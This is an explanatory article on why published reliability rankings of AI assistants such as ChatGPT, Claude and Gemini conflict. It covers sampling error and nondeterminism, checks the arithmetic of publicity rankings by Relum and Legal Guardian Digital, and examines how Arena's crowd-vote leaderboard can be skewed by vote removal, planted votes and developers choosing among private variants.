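# Comparing the reliability of AI assistants: why informal rankings mislead and what a rigorous public test requires

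## What a reliability ranking of AI assistants claims

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity, are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. People ask them about tax, medicines, the news and their legal rights, and some of the answers are wrong. A reliability ranking orders the assistants by how far users can depend on their answers, usually with a score for each.

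Many such rankings exist, and they contradict one another. Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* gives scores for six AI tools that the British consumer organisation tested in September 2025. The news-rating company NewsGuard (2025) audited ten assistants that August, and The Decoder published figures for individual assistants. Relum, which supplies games to online casinos, ranked ten chatbots in December 2025, according to News Ghana's *ChatGPT Scores Worst for Workplace Reliability Study*. PhoneArena's *Which popular AI chatbots hallucinate the most?* and Techeconomy's *Most Reliable Chatbots for Everyday Jobs* (2026) both reported a list from Legal Guardian Digital, a search-marketing firm for lawyers.

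| Assistant | Higher placing | Lower placing |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1st of 6: Which?, September 2025 | 9th of 10: NewsGuard, August 2025 |
| Claude | 1st of 10: NewsGuard, August 2025 | 9th of 10: Relum, December 2025 |
| Gemini | 2nd of 10: NewsGuard, August 2025 | 8th: Legal Guardian Digital, May 2026 |
| ChatGPT | 6th: Legal Guardian Digital, May 2026 | 10th of 10: Relum, December 2025 |

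These placings can conflict even if nobody made a mistake, because each list measured something different. Which? had experts mark answers to everyday consumer questions. NewsGuard counted how often an assistant repeated a false claim from the news. The other two firms each combined error rates, customer ratings and service outages in their own way. The lists do agree in places. Meta AI finished last in the Which? and Legal Guardian Digital lists, and no higher than joint seventh of ten in the other two.

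Rankings can differ even when they use similar measures. When Which? ran a later test with 15 money questions, Gemini came first and Perplexity, which had won the publisher's earlier test, tied for last of five. The marking scheme was similar, but the questions had changed, the products had probably changed too, and some of the reversal may have been luck.

### Models, assistants and benchmarks

A model is the trained AI system that produces text, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. An assistant is the product people use, which combines a model with an app, the company's standing instructions, web search, memory of earlier conversations and the user's current settings. Two products from one company can therefore perform differently. Google offers both the Gemini app and AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Which? scored Gemini five points higher than AI Overviews in the money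 test. OpenAI objected to ChatGPT's result in that test, saying its own trials with search switched on had produced different answers. Which? had earlier warned readers that web search is often off by default.

Developers can also reach a model through an API, an interface that lets software send questions without going through the consumer app. Many tests run this way because it is quick and tidy. These tests measure the model, and their results may not apply to the assistant.

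A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a leaderboard is a public table that orders models or assistants by score. Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, is a benchmark of deliberately easy questions with a leaderboard of about eighteen models. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with correct answers on every attempt for just over 92% of the question families (a family is a question and its close variants). With the same questions and models, but a scoring rule that requires only one correct answer in several attempts, the top twelve models all score between 99.3% and 100%, which leaves little difference to rank them by.

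### Who makes the lists

Most rankings that readers see are informal, and they come in three kinds. The first is the publicity "study", in which a company compiles some figures, sends them to news sites and gets its name into the story. The lists from Relum and Legal Guardian Digital look like this. So does one reported by Raconteur, in which PsyFi Money, a financial comparison site, ranked ChatGPT first of five. Some of these firms know the field. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) takes its headline figure from Saturn, a financial technology company. Saturn surely understands money questions better than a casino supplier does, but it may also have more of a stake in the result.

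On a crowd-vote leaderboard, a visitor types a question, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and votes for the better one. The site converts a very large number of these votes into a score for each model.

Magazine reviewers and video makers also publish rankings based on their own trials. Taylor (2026), in *We Gave AI Chatbots 5 Financial Challenges. Here's How They Did*, gave chatbots five real-life problems and compared their advice with that of human financial planners. Such a comparison can be careful and worth reading, but five problems are a very small sample.

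In independent product testing, an organisation with no commercial stake in the products puts them all through the same written procedure and publishes the method along with the results. Manufacturers have no say in which products are tested or what the tester publishes. Consumer organisations test washing machines and child car seats this way.

### Why the same question gets different answers

An AI assistant can answer the same question differently each time, no matter who tests it. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random, with likelier tokens picked more often. Two runs of the same question can diverge at any token, and one of them may end in a wrong answer.

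Developers can switch this randomness off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token, but answers still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the remaining variation to server load. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add up numbers. Because computers round at each step, the order can change the result. For example, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. The differences inside a model are normally far smaller, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

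Thinking Machines tested how much this matters by sending an open-weight Qwen model the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 texts were identical.

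Both birthplaces are correct. A change in an answer's wording matters to a reliability test only when a right answer becomes a wrong one. An assistant with web search may also change its answer because it finds different pages the next day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has looked for changes of substance by asking leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 of those questions. The models answered many of them accurately, but the fact checkers also found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a case where one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

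Changes in a model's answers from one run to the next may affect a ranking less than anecdotes suggest. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports a test on Scrum, a project management method, in which each model answered the full question set five times. No model's score moved by more than 1.6 percentage points between runs, and the order of the models stayed the same. Individual answers can change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and these changes largely cancel out over a whole test.

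Repeating a question is only one way to check stability. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes it from a second check, in which the tester changes details of the prompt that should not matter and sees whether the model's behaviour changes. Neither check shows how the assistants would have done on a different set of questions.

### How equally good assistants finish far apart

Suppose an assistant would answer 80% of all everyday consumer questions correctly, and a tester asks it 40 of them. The expected result is 32 correct answers, but the assistant might well get 29 or 35 because of sampling error, the chance variation in which questions are in the set and how the assistant answers them that day.

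The usual measure of it is the standard error: the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited number of similar questions would give. Where each answer is simply right or wrong, the formula is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the true share of right answers and n is the number of questions. With p = 0.8 and n = 40, that gives √(0.16 ÷ 40), or about 0.063. So the standard error is about 6 percentage points. In roughly two tests out of three the measured score will fall within that distance of the truth, between about 74% and 86%. In the third it will fall further off.

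If a second assistant has exactly the same ability and is tested in the same way, chance affects its score independently of the first assistant's. The gap between the two scores therefore varies more than either score does, with a standard error of 6.3 × √2, or about 9 points. Two equally good assistants would finish ten or more points apart in about one such comparison in three. So if the first assistant gets 34 questions right and the second gets 30, their published scores of 85% and 75% don't clearly show that the first is better.

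The more assistants a ranking includes, the larger the gap that chance alone tends to produce between first and last place. If six assistants are all right 80% of the time, and each answers 40 questions, the gap between the highest and lowest scores will average about 16 percentage points. One assistant will rank first, or several will tie for first, even though all six are equally reliable.

These calculations assume that chance affects each assistant's score independently. Testers normally give all the assistants the same questions, so a hard set lowers every score and the gaps between equally reliable assistants tend to shrink. How much they shrink depends on how often the assistants get the same questions wrong. Grading answers on a scale, rather than as right or wrong, also changes the figure. Six points is a reasonable first estimate for a 40-question test, but the exact figure will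 vary from test to test.

Asking more questions reduces the standard error slowly, since halving it takes four times as many. The assistant in the example has a standard error of about 3 points at 160 questions and a little over 1 at 1,000. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends printing the number of questions and the standard error next to every score, which would let readers see whether a gap deserves attention. But *Position* (2025) argues against the standard way of calculating error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and one of the real benchmarks it re-examines has 20.

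### What "A beats B" means

Anyone who ranks assistant A above assistant B is claiming that A beats B on some measure, for some users, at some date. Headlines tend to leave out the measure, the users and the date. In one result from September 2025, Perplexity scored seven points more than ChatGPT when Which? experts marked their answers to 40 consumer questions, asked from a UK location in a clean browser. That is a respectable finding, but it is much narrower than "Perplexity is the most reliable assistant".

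Informal rankings often leave out what was measured. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok credibility study shows Google misleads less* turned NewsGuard's figures on false claims in the news into a numbered list of the "most credible AI tools", although credibility covers far more than that. Even a broad study of news has this limit. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed four assistants on news and current affairs, but their findings can't show which of the four is best on pensions. The winner may also depend on which measure is used within a single study. In the PsyFi Money comparison that Raconteur described, ChatGPT had the highest overall score, but Claude was the most suitable for beginners.

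Users also differ in language and location, and both can affect how reliable an assistant is for them. Desmarais, in *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*, cites a report in the French newspaper Les Echos that Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, repeated false information 58% of the time in English and 31% in French when asked about France, President Macron and his wife. When Which? asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning the UK, three of the five tools gave information that would not have applied to a British customer, though an American might have rated those answers quite highly.

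Dates matter because both the products and the test questions change. According to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the leading assistants' combined failure rate on prompts about false news claims fell from 40% to 25% in one month; by August it had risen to 35%. In the same audits, the share of Perplexity's answers containing false claims rose from zero in August 2024 to 47% a year later. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported in August 2026 that popular chatbots had mostly debunked a set of false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The assistants may have improved by then, or those narratives may have been easier to debunk, and we can't tell which from the headline results alone.

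## Checking a published ranking before believing it

A reader can check most rankings without putting a single question to an assistant. Six questions cover most of what goes wrong:

1. Who made the ranking, and what do they gain from it?
2. Which products did they test, in which versions and with which settings?
3. What did they ask, and how many questions were there?
4. Who decided which answers were wrong, and by what rule?
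5. Can anyone else see the questions, the answers and the marks?
6. Do the published figures add up to the published scores?

Which? answers most of these questions in one paragraph of the press release about its September 2025 test. It names the tools, gives the number of questions it asked and lists what its experts assessed: accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. It also prints the scores. The top four tools finished within three points of one another, which is too close to separate them with 40 questions.

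If a publisher leaves some of the six questions unanswered, the ranking may still be right, but nobody can tell what its scores mean. Settings alone can double an error rate. The Decoder reported on Halluhard, a benchmark of 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated (stated false information as fact) in about 30% of cases with web search and about 60% without it. If a ranking gives one error rate for "Claude" and doesn't mention search, readers can't tell whether search was on.

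A "hallucination rate" can also be much narrower than it sounds. Dilmegani's *AI Hallucination* describes a test of 37 models by the research firm AIMultiple. Each model gets a CNN news article and a question about it, and must reply with one word, one number or "not given". One question is in which century oil painting spread to Northern Europe. The article doesn't contain the answer, so AIMultiple counts any century as a hallucination, even the right one. Software checks for an exact match with the correct answer, and an AI model judges answers worded differently. A second model rechecks the failures, and people settle the doubtful cases.

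Even the latest models had hallucination rates above 15% on these 60 questions. AIMultiple explains its method, so a reader can see the limits of that figure. The test measures how carefully a model reads a supplied text, so a high score wouldn't show that the model knows the rules on inheritance tax. With only 60 questions, a rate of 15% also has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points.

### Relum's ranking of December 2025

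Relum scored ten chatbots for "reliability risk" at work, on a scale from 0 to 99 where higher is worse, and gave ChatGPT 99. The score combined four measurements: how often the chatbot gave false information, its customer ratings, the consistency of its responses, and the share of time it was unavailable.

Relum sells casinos games and tools for running tournaments, according to Focus Gaming News' *Edmond Ghulyan*, so it has no obvious reason to favour one chatbot over another. Reboot Online's *Gambling & Casino Digital PR Agency*, a sales page aimed at casino brands, says that press coverage and links from other websites together raise such companies' place in search results. Many reputable sites won't link directly to gambling companies, so Loopex Digital's *How to Do Digital PR for iGaming & Casino Websites* recommends publishing original data that journalists will want to use.

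This practice is common. Study Hall's *Who Wants Link Juice?* traced research findings credited to companies including an online casino directory and a ukulele site to a single PR operation called Journo Research. The Brussels Times' *Gambling companies increasingly hijack the media* describes gambling firms getting into the news in a similar way. A company that wants coverage gains more from a surprising result, such as "ChatGPT is the least reliable," than from a careful one, though none of this proves that Relum made its ranking for the links.

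News Ghana names the ten chatbots but not the model versions, and doesn't say whether web search was on, so it's hard to tell exactly which products were tested. One of the ten, Botpress, is a platform companies use to build their own chatbots, so it isn't clear what a single false-answer rate for it would describe.

The coverage says even less about the questions. News Ghana mentions "multiple workplace scenarios" and a comparison with "verified information sources", and Today Africa says that Relum "stress-tested" the chatbots. Neither says how many questions Relum asked or who marked the answers. News Ghana refers readers to a full report by Relum, but a search in early December 2026 didn't find one.

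Relum's false-answer rates also put Perplexity and Gemini in the opposite order from NewsGuard's audit four months earlier. Relum gave Perplexity 13% and Gemini 38%, while NewsGuard gave Perplexity 47% and, as The Decoder reported, Gemini 17%. Both pairs of figures could be right, since NewsGuard's audit covered only news claims.

A broader test disagrees with Relum too. The marketing firm Neil Patel put 600 prompts on marketing, business and consumer matters to six assistants and had people grade the answers. *AI hallucinations are still real, BUT the studies are missing the point* gives results from what appears to be the same test: ChatGPT had the most fully correct answers (59.7%) and Grok the fewest (39.6%). Relum had Grok giving the fewest false answers of all ten. (The same test also shows how much depends on what one counts. Claude was fully correct less often than ChatGPT, at 55.1%,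 but had the lowest error rate, at 6.2%.)

### Recalculating Relum's scores

News Ghana reports that the false-answer rate made up 50% of Relum's score. That figure is enough to check the arithmetic, even without the other weights.

Percentages, star ratings and hours of downtime can't simply be added together, so anyone who builds a composite score (one number made from several measurements) first has to put them on a common scale. A usual way is to give the best assistant on each measurement 0, the worst 100, and the others a number in proportion. The lowest false-answer rate in Relum's list is 8% and the highest is 38%, so

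scaled rate = (rate − 8) ÷ (38 − 8) × 100

risk score = ½ × scaled rate + ½ × everything else

where "everything else" is some weighted average of the other three measurements and lies between 0 and 100. Gemini has the highest false-answer rate, so its scaled rate is 100 and its risk score can't be lower than 50. Relum gave it 13. Claude's scaled rate is 30, which means a score between 15 and 65. Relum gave it 75.

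The table shows each reported score next to the range this calculation allows. The figures come from News Ghana, except Grok's downtime, which comes from Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s Grok records lowest hallucination rate in AI reliability study*.

| Assistant | False answers | Downtime | Relum's risk score | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35% | 0.81% | 99 | 45–95 |
| Claude | 17% | 0.77% | 75 | 15–65 |
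| Meta AI | 15% | not reported | 70 | 12–62 |
| Botpress | 15% | 0.37% | 41 | 12–62 |
| Perplexity | 13% | 0.18% | 31 | 8–58 |
| Gemini | 38% | 0.05% | 13 | 50–100 |
| Copilot | 27% | not reported | 11 | 32–82 |
| Grok | 8% | 0.07% | 6 | 0–50 |
| DeepSeek | 14% | 0% | 4 | 10–60 |
| Kimi | 13% | not reported | 3 | 8–58 |

Only Botpress, Perplexity and Grok have scores inside the possible range.

The false-answer rates have little to do with the final order. Across the ten assistants, the correlation between false-answer rate and risk score is about 0.27, where 1 means that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 means no linear relationship. For the seven assistants with a reported downtime, risk score has a correlation of 0.98 with downtime and 0.38 with false-answer rate. Sorting those seven by downtime gives Relum's order, except that Gemini and Grok swap places. Downtime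 probably doesn't explain Meta AI's risk score of 70, since News Ghana reports that Meta AI was rarely unavailable, but its low customer rating and consistency score might.

Relum may have scaled its figures differently, so it's worth trying some alternatives:

- Suppose Relum used the percentages as they stand, so that 38% false answers counts as 38. Half of that is 19, which is still more than Gemini's entire score of 13. Copilot, DeepSeek and Kimi fail in the same way.
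- Suppose Relum replaced each measurement with a rank. Gemini is still last on false answers, and so still can't score below 50.
- Suppose Relum added up the parts and then stretched the totals to fill the range up to 99. That could move every number in the table, but it couldn't change the order, and the order is wrong too. On the 0-to-100 scaling, false answers put Gemini 38 points behind Botpress. Its shorter downtime could win back at most 20 of them, even if downtime made up the whole other half of the score. Yet Relum placed Gemini 28 points ahead.

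Multiplying each assistant's false-answer rate by its downtime, instead of adding the two, reproduces Relum's order exactly for the seven assistants with known downtimes. But then "50% of the score" has no clear meaning, and a chatbot that never went offline would get a perfect score however many false answers it gave.

So either Relum used an unusual formula, or some of the figures are wrong, or the journalists misunderstood the weights. An outsider can't tell which. The figures do show that a headline about ChatGPT's reliability rests largely on outages. Downtime of 0.81% comes to about six hours a month. That is a nuisance, but people notice an outage and can switch to another service, whereas they may never notice a false answer. The figure is incomplete even as a measure of outages. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* points out that a service can count as online while log-in or information retrieval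 is failing.

### Legal Guardian Digital's ranking of May 2026

Five months later Legal Guardian Digital published a similar list of nine chatbots, this time with Perplexity first and ChatGPT sixth. The business directory Clutch lists the firm as a Denver agency with two to nine employees. It helps lawyers get noticed online and also sells "AI visibility", and a widely reported ranking brings the firm itself publicity.

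The four measurements were much the same as Relum's. So were many of the numbers.

| Assistant | Customer rating, Relum → Legal Guardian | Consistency | False answers | Downtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.7 → 4.7 | 4.0 → 4.0 | 35% → 30% | 0.81% → 0.02% |
| Perplexity | 4.6 → 4.6 | 3.5 → 3.5 | 13% → 13% | 0.18% → 0% |
| Grok | 4.5 → 4.5 | 3.5 → 3.5 | 8% → 15% | 0.07% → 0% |

News coverage gives customer ratings from both lists for five assistants, and consistency scores from both lists for five. Every rating and score is the same on both lists. Customer ratings could easily stay the same for five months, since News Ghana says Relum took them from review sites. It's harder to see how two separate tests of consistency would agree to the decimal every time. Either both firms took the consistency scores from the same place, or the later list borrowed them from the earlier one.

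Some of the false-answer rates also match: both lists give Perplexity 13%, DeepSeek 14% and Copilot 27%. Techeconomy quotes Legal Guardian Digital's chief executive, Austin Hunt, on what happens "when you actually measure error rates and uptime", but with exact matches for three of the seven assistants that can be compared, it seems unlikely that all seven were freshly tested. DeepSeek's figure may have an older source. *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, by Bao, Xu and Mendelevitch, reported a rate of 14.3% for one DeepSeek model, though that could be a coincidence. Legal Guardian Digital's original report might have named its sources, but a search for it failed, as did the search for Relum's.

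ChatGPT therefore rose from last to sixth because its false-answer rate fell by five percentage points and its downtime almost disappeared, not because of customer ratings or consistency. Kimi fell from first to fourth as its false-answer rate rose from 13% to 27%. Kimi may have become much worse in five months, or the two firms may have taken their figures from different tests.

Legal Guardian Digital's final scores are at least consistent with its false-answer rates, assuming false answers again count for half. News coverage doesn't give the weights, but under that assumption, all five assistants with both a false-answer rate and a final score fall within the possible range. The false-answer rates, which matter most to a user, could still be inaccurate. Both lists are also out of date, because the leading assistants now run on newer models than they did in May 2026.

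### What happens to a ranking in the news

Both rankings reached readers through news sites that mostly repeated them. The news page of MEXC (2025), a cryptocurrency exchange, carried a story about Relum's list on 11 December that opens with the same paragraphs as Today Africa's story. News Ghana led with ChatGPT's bad score. Teslarati, which covers Elon Musk's companies, led with Grok's low false-answer rate, although Grok came third in the overall ranking. RobotDyn's *Grok Outpaces ChatGPT in AI Bot Reliability Race* changed the false-answer rate to a rate of "false positives", which are false alarms, such as when a medical test finds a disease in a healthy person. All five stories rest on one source, though a reader who came across them all might think the finding was well established.

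Copying also introduces contradictions. PhoneArena reported that Claude had the lowest uptime in Legal Guardian Digital's list, at 99.68%. Cát Tiên's *Perplexity surpasses ChatGPT in reliability in daily work* gave DeepSeek 99.52%, which is lower, so at least one of the two articles is wrong.

Sometimes a headline changes the finding. In September 2026 Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 shopping questions, five times each. *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (The News International, 2026) reported that 86% of the questions produced a "repeatable factual conflict", with the assistants disagreeing about things like prices and specifications. Cawley (2026), in *Study*, instead reported that the assistants got shopping questions wrong 86% of the time.

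Conflicting answers to 86% of questions do not mean that 86% of answers are wrong. If three assistants give the right price and the fourth gives a wrong one, the question has produced a conflict, but only a quarter of the answers are wrong. If every conflict were like that, about 22% of the answers would be wrong (86% ÷ 4). The real share could be higher or lower, and it can't be determined from the 86% figure alone.

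### Personal rankings and viral clips

A reviewer's head-to-head comparison is easier to judge than a publicity study because readers can usually see what the reviewer did. In G2's *I Tested Perplexity vs. ChatGPT*, one person gives both assistants the same prompts for tasks such as fact-checking and writing. TechRadar's *Perplexity vs. ChatGPT* is a similar one-person comparison. The reviewers use the apps as a reader would and can describe what a score leaves out, such as how easy it is to check an answer against its sources.

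Such comparisons are weak as rankings, though, mainly because they include so few tasks. If two assistants each handle 80% of tasks correctly, and their errors are independent, one will still outscore the other on a five-task test about two-thirds of the time.

The reviewer also knows which assistant wrote each answer. G2's reviewer had used Perplexity since its launch in late 2022, and nobody can use a product for years without forming a view of it. That view can tip the decision when two answers are close. (Crowd-vote leaderboards hide the names for this reason.)

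Trying each task only once adds more noise. *Attorneys are wasting money on AI rank tracking visibility reports. Here’s why* (Meraz) describes an experiment in which the research company SparkToro gave ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI 2,961 identical prompts asking for brand recommendations. The chance of getting the same list twice was less than 1 in 100. Factual answers should vary less than recommendations, but a reviewer who asks for "the best laptop for a student" and prefers one assistant's list might have preferred the other's if they had asked again a minute later.

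Viral comparison videos have all these problems and, worse, their makers choose the failures because they are funny. As Rojas notes, an assistant that usually gets a simple sum right may still get it wrong occasionally if someone asks a hundred times. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of at least one wrong answer in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If 10,000 people each film one attempt, about 100 will have a mistake to post. Viewers see some of those 100 and none of the other 9,900, so they can't learn from the clips how often the assistant fails. A clip may also leave out an earlier message or a custom instruction that caused the strange answer.

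A genuine clip can show that a failure is possible. One wrong answer disproves a claim that an assistant never makes a certain kind of mistake, and it gives testers a question they can ask every assistant many times to find out how common the mistake is. Clips and reviews are useful for finding failures that nobody thought to test for.

Personal trials are also useful for judging whether an assistant suits one's own work. Fortune (2025) reported that the researcher Ethan Mollick sorts AI tools into those good for chats, for work and for hard problems, and compares choosing between them to choosing between a sports car and a pickup truck. An accountant might learn from an afternoon's trial which assistant best handles their office's spreadsheets, which they cannot learn from a general ranking.

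Such a trial works best with real tasks whose answers the user can check, and with someone else removing the assistants' names before the user marks the answers. Ten tasks will usually reveal an assistant that is very bad at the job, but they won't distinguish between two good ones. A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an assistant that gets a quarter of such tasks wrong will still get all ten right about one time in eighteen.

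## What crowd votes measure

Crowd-vote leaderboards replace one reviewer's opinion with the votes of thousands of people. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena. Its legal owner is Arena Intelligence, Inc., according to LMArena's *Privacy Policy* (2025).

Some of Arena's customers are the companies whose models it ranks. Since September 2025 it has sold analyses of models' performance, based on visitors' feedback, to AI developers and other businesses, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the service was earning $100 million a year by June 2026. In October investors invested another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised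 a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena therefore has a reason to please developers, though it would have little to sell if the public stopped trusting its rankings.

### From votes to ratings

Arena shows two answers to a visitor's prompt side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote. It also filters out conversations that mention a model or its maker, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the site.

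Visitors mostly judge models rather than the assistants people use at home. Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer could choose the standing instructions its model received on the site, and these could differ from those in the developer's own app.

A plain count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. Each AI model gets a rating, and the chance that A beats B depends only on d, A's rating minus B's:

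chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model that leads by 20 points wins about 53 of every 100 votes and loses about 47, because 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.05)) is about 0.53. A model that leads by 100 points wins about 64.

A computer searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each model. The method can compare two models even if no one has voted on that pair. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A's rating is about 200 points above C's, and the formula predicts that A would beat C about 76% of the time.

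Arena lists a model once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more, according to the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. If a model has 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, its win share has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 3,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. In a close contest, each percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the rating has a standard error of about 6 points, compared with about 11 for a model with 1,000 votes. Ties make both figures somewhat smaller. The gap between two models with 3,000 votes each has a standard error of about 9 points, so a 20-point lead is probably real, but a 5-point lead could easily be due to chance.

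### How few votes can change first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, and the second-placed version moved into first when two of its losses, to models ranked 43rd and 45th, were removed. Losing to a much lower-rated model reduces a rating more than losing to an equal, because a model that leads by 400 points is expected to win 91% of the time.

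Huang and colleagues used an algorithm to pick the most damaging votes, and losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Their result shows that the top two models were practically tied. Arena also publishes rankings that allow for statistical uncertainty, but in some of the vote sets they examined, a model with sole first place still lost that status after a small removal. By contrast, on MT-bench, a test with 80 carefully designed questions and expert markers, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the leader. MT-bench covered only six models, which may have helped to keep the top places apart.

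People can also rig the ranking deliberately. Huang and colleagues summarise earlier work in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of Arena's ranking. Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this. Other researchers found that an attacker can work out which model wrote an answer and then vote for or against it. Careless voting can also change the ranking. In a third study, replacing 10% of votes with coin flips moved two models by up to five places.

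Arena limits the number of votes from each internet address, uses tests to keep out bots and looks for unusual voting patterns. Chiang and colleagues tested an early detector on 25 normal users and 25 whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times. At its stricter setting, the detector caught 13 of the 25 bad users and wrongly flagged one normal user. An attacker who asks sensible questions would presumably be harder to catch.

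### Choosing the best of many private entries

The best-known criticism of Arena concerns the developers rather than the voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million battles (Arena's word for its paired contests) and 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena, so they had both inside experience and a competitor's interest.

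"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 study of Chatbot Arena, found that developers could enter several unreleased variants of a model under code names, see the scores privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Google tested 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories tested none. The researchers identified the variants by asking each anonymous model who had made it, so the counts are approximate.

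Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. If 27 variants had the same true rating and 3,000 votes each, each score would have a standard error of about 6 points. The highest score would be, on average, about two standard errors too high, or about 13 points. With 1,000 votes each, the excess would be about 22 points.

Singh and colleagues suggested a much larger effect. They reported a simulated gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in one passage, and about 100 points from 10 in another. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had assumed the spread between variants that produced these figures. LMArena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

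Arena's argument is the stronger one on luck. The same rough calculation gives a gain from luck of about 14 points for 50 variants, close to Arena's figure. A 50-point gain from 20 variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, more than four times what chance would produce with 3,000 votes. Most of that spread would have to come from real differences in how much voters like the variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in Arena's defence, distinguishes these differences from luck and argues that helping a developer find its best variant is part of a benchmark's purpose.

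The researchers also tested Arena itself by entering two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped. They did, and given those margins, chance alone would produce a gap of 17 points or more about one time in four. But the reply doesn't address the complaint, because a developer that can publish the higher score and discard the lower one benefits from such chance differences. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, which suggests that real differences between variants can add to this benefit.

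#### Whether fresh votes remove the bias

Arena's main defence is that voting continues after release, so any early luck fades. This is right about luck. If the private votes stay in the calculation, a lucky excess of 13 points after 3,000 private votes falls to about 8 points after 2,000 post-release votes and to about 1 point after 30,000. If Arena counts only post-release votes, the excess disappears immediately.

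In its reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Arena now labels the score of any model it tested before release as preliminary until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but it doesn't say how many that is. A news story written on launch day, when luck affects the score most, may still use the preliminary score.

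New votes don't remove the real part of the advantage a developer gains by choosing among variants. If the developer has chosen the one with the friendliest manner, the next 100,000 voters will probably like that manner too. The Decoder reported that Arena's operators consider it a good thing if testing helps developers please more people. That view is reasonable for readers who want to know which model people enjoy, but those who use the ranking as a guide to reliability will be misled, however many votes come in.

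#### Whether every developer had the same chance

LMArena denied favouritism. It said that a policy published in March 2024 let every developer enter as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for companies such as OpenAI and xAI. That weakens the charge that LMArena reserved private testing for a few developers. But LMArena also said in that reply that a future version of the policy would state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing version hadn't made this clear.

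### Vote data and removed models

Each battle also gives the developers data they can use to improve their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) shared 29.7%. Large developers entered more models, and Arena showed some of them far more often. A single OpenAI or Google model took part in about 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for the small developer Reka.

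LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models, which left out open-weight families such as Llama, and said the correct share was 40.9%. The May 2025 version of the paper lists 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, or 38.6% combined. The two totals are now close, but the inequality between individual developers remains.

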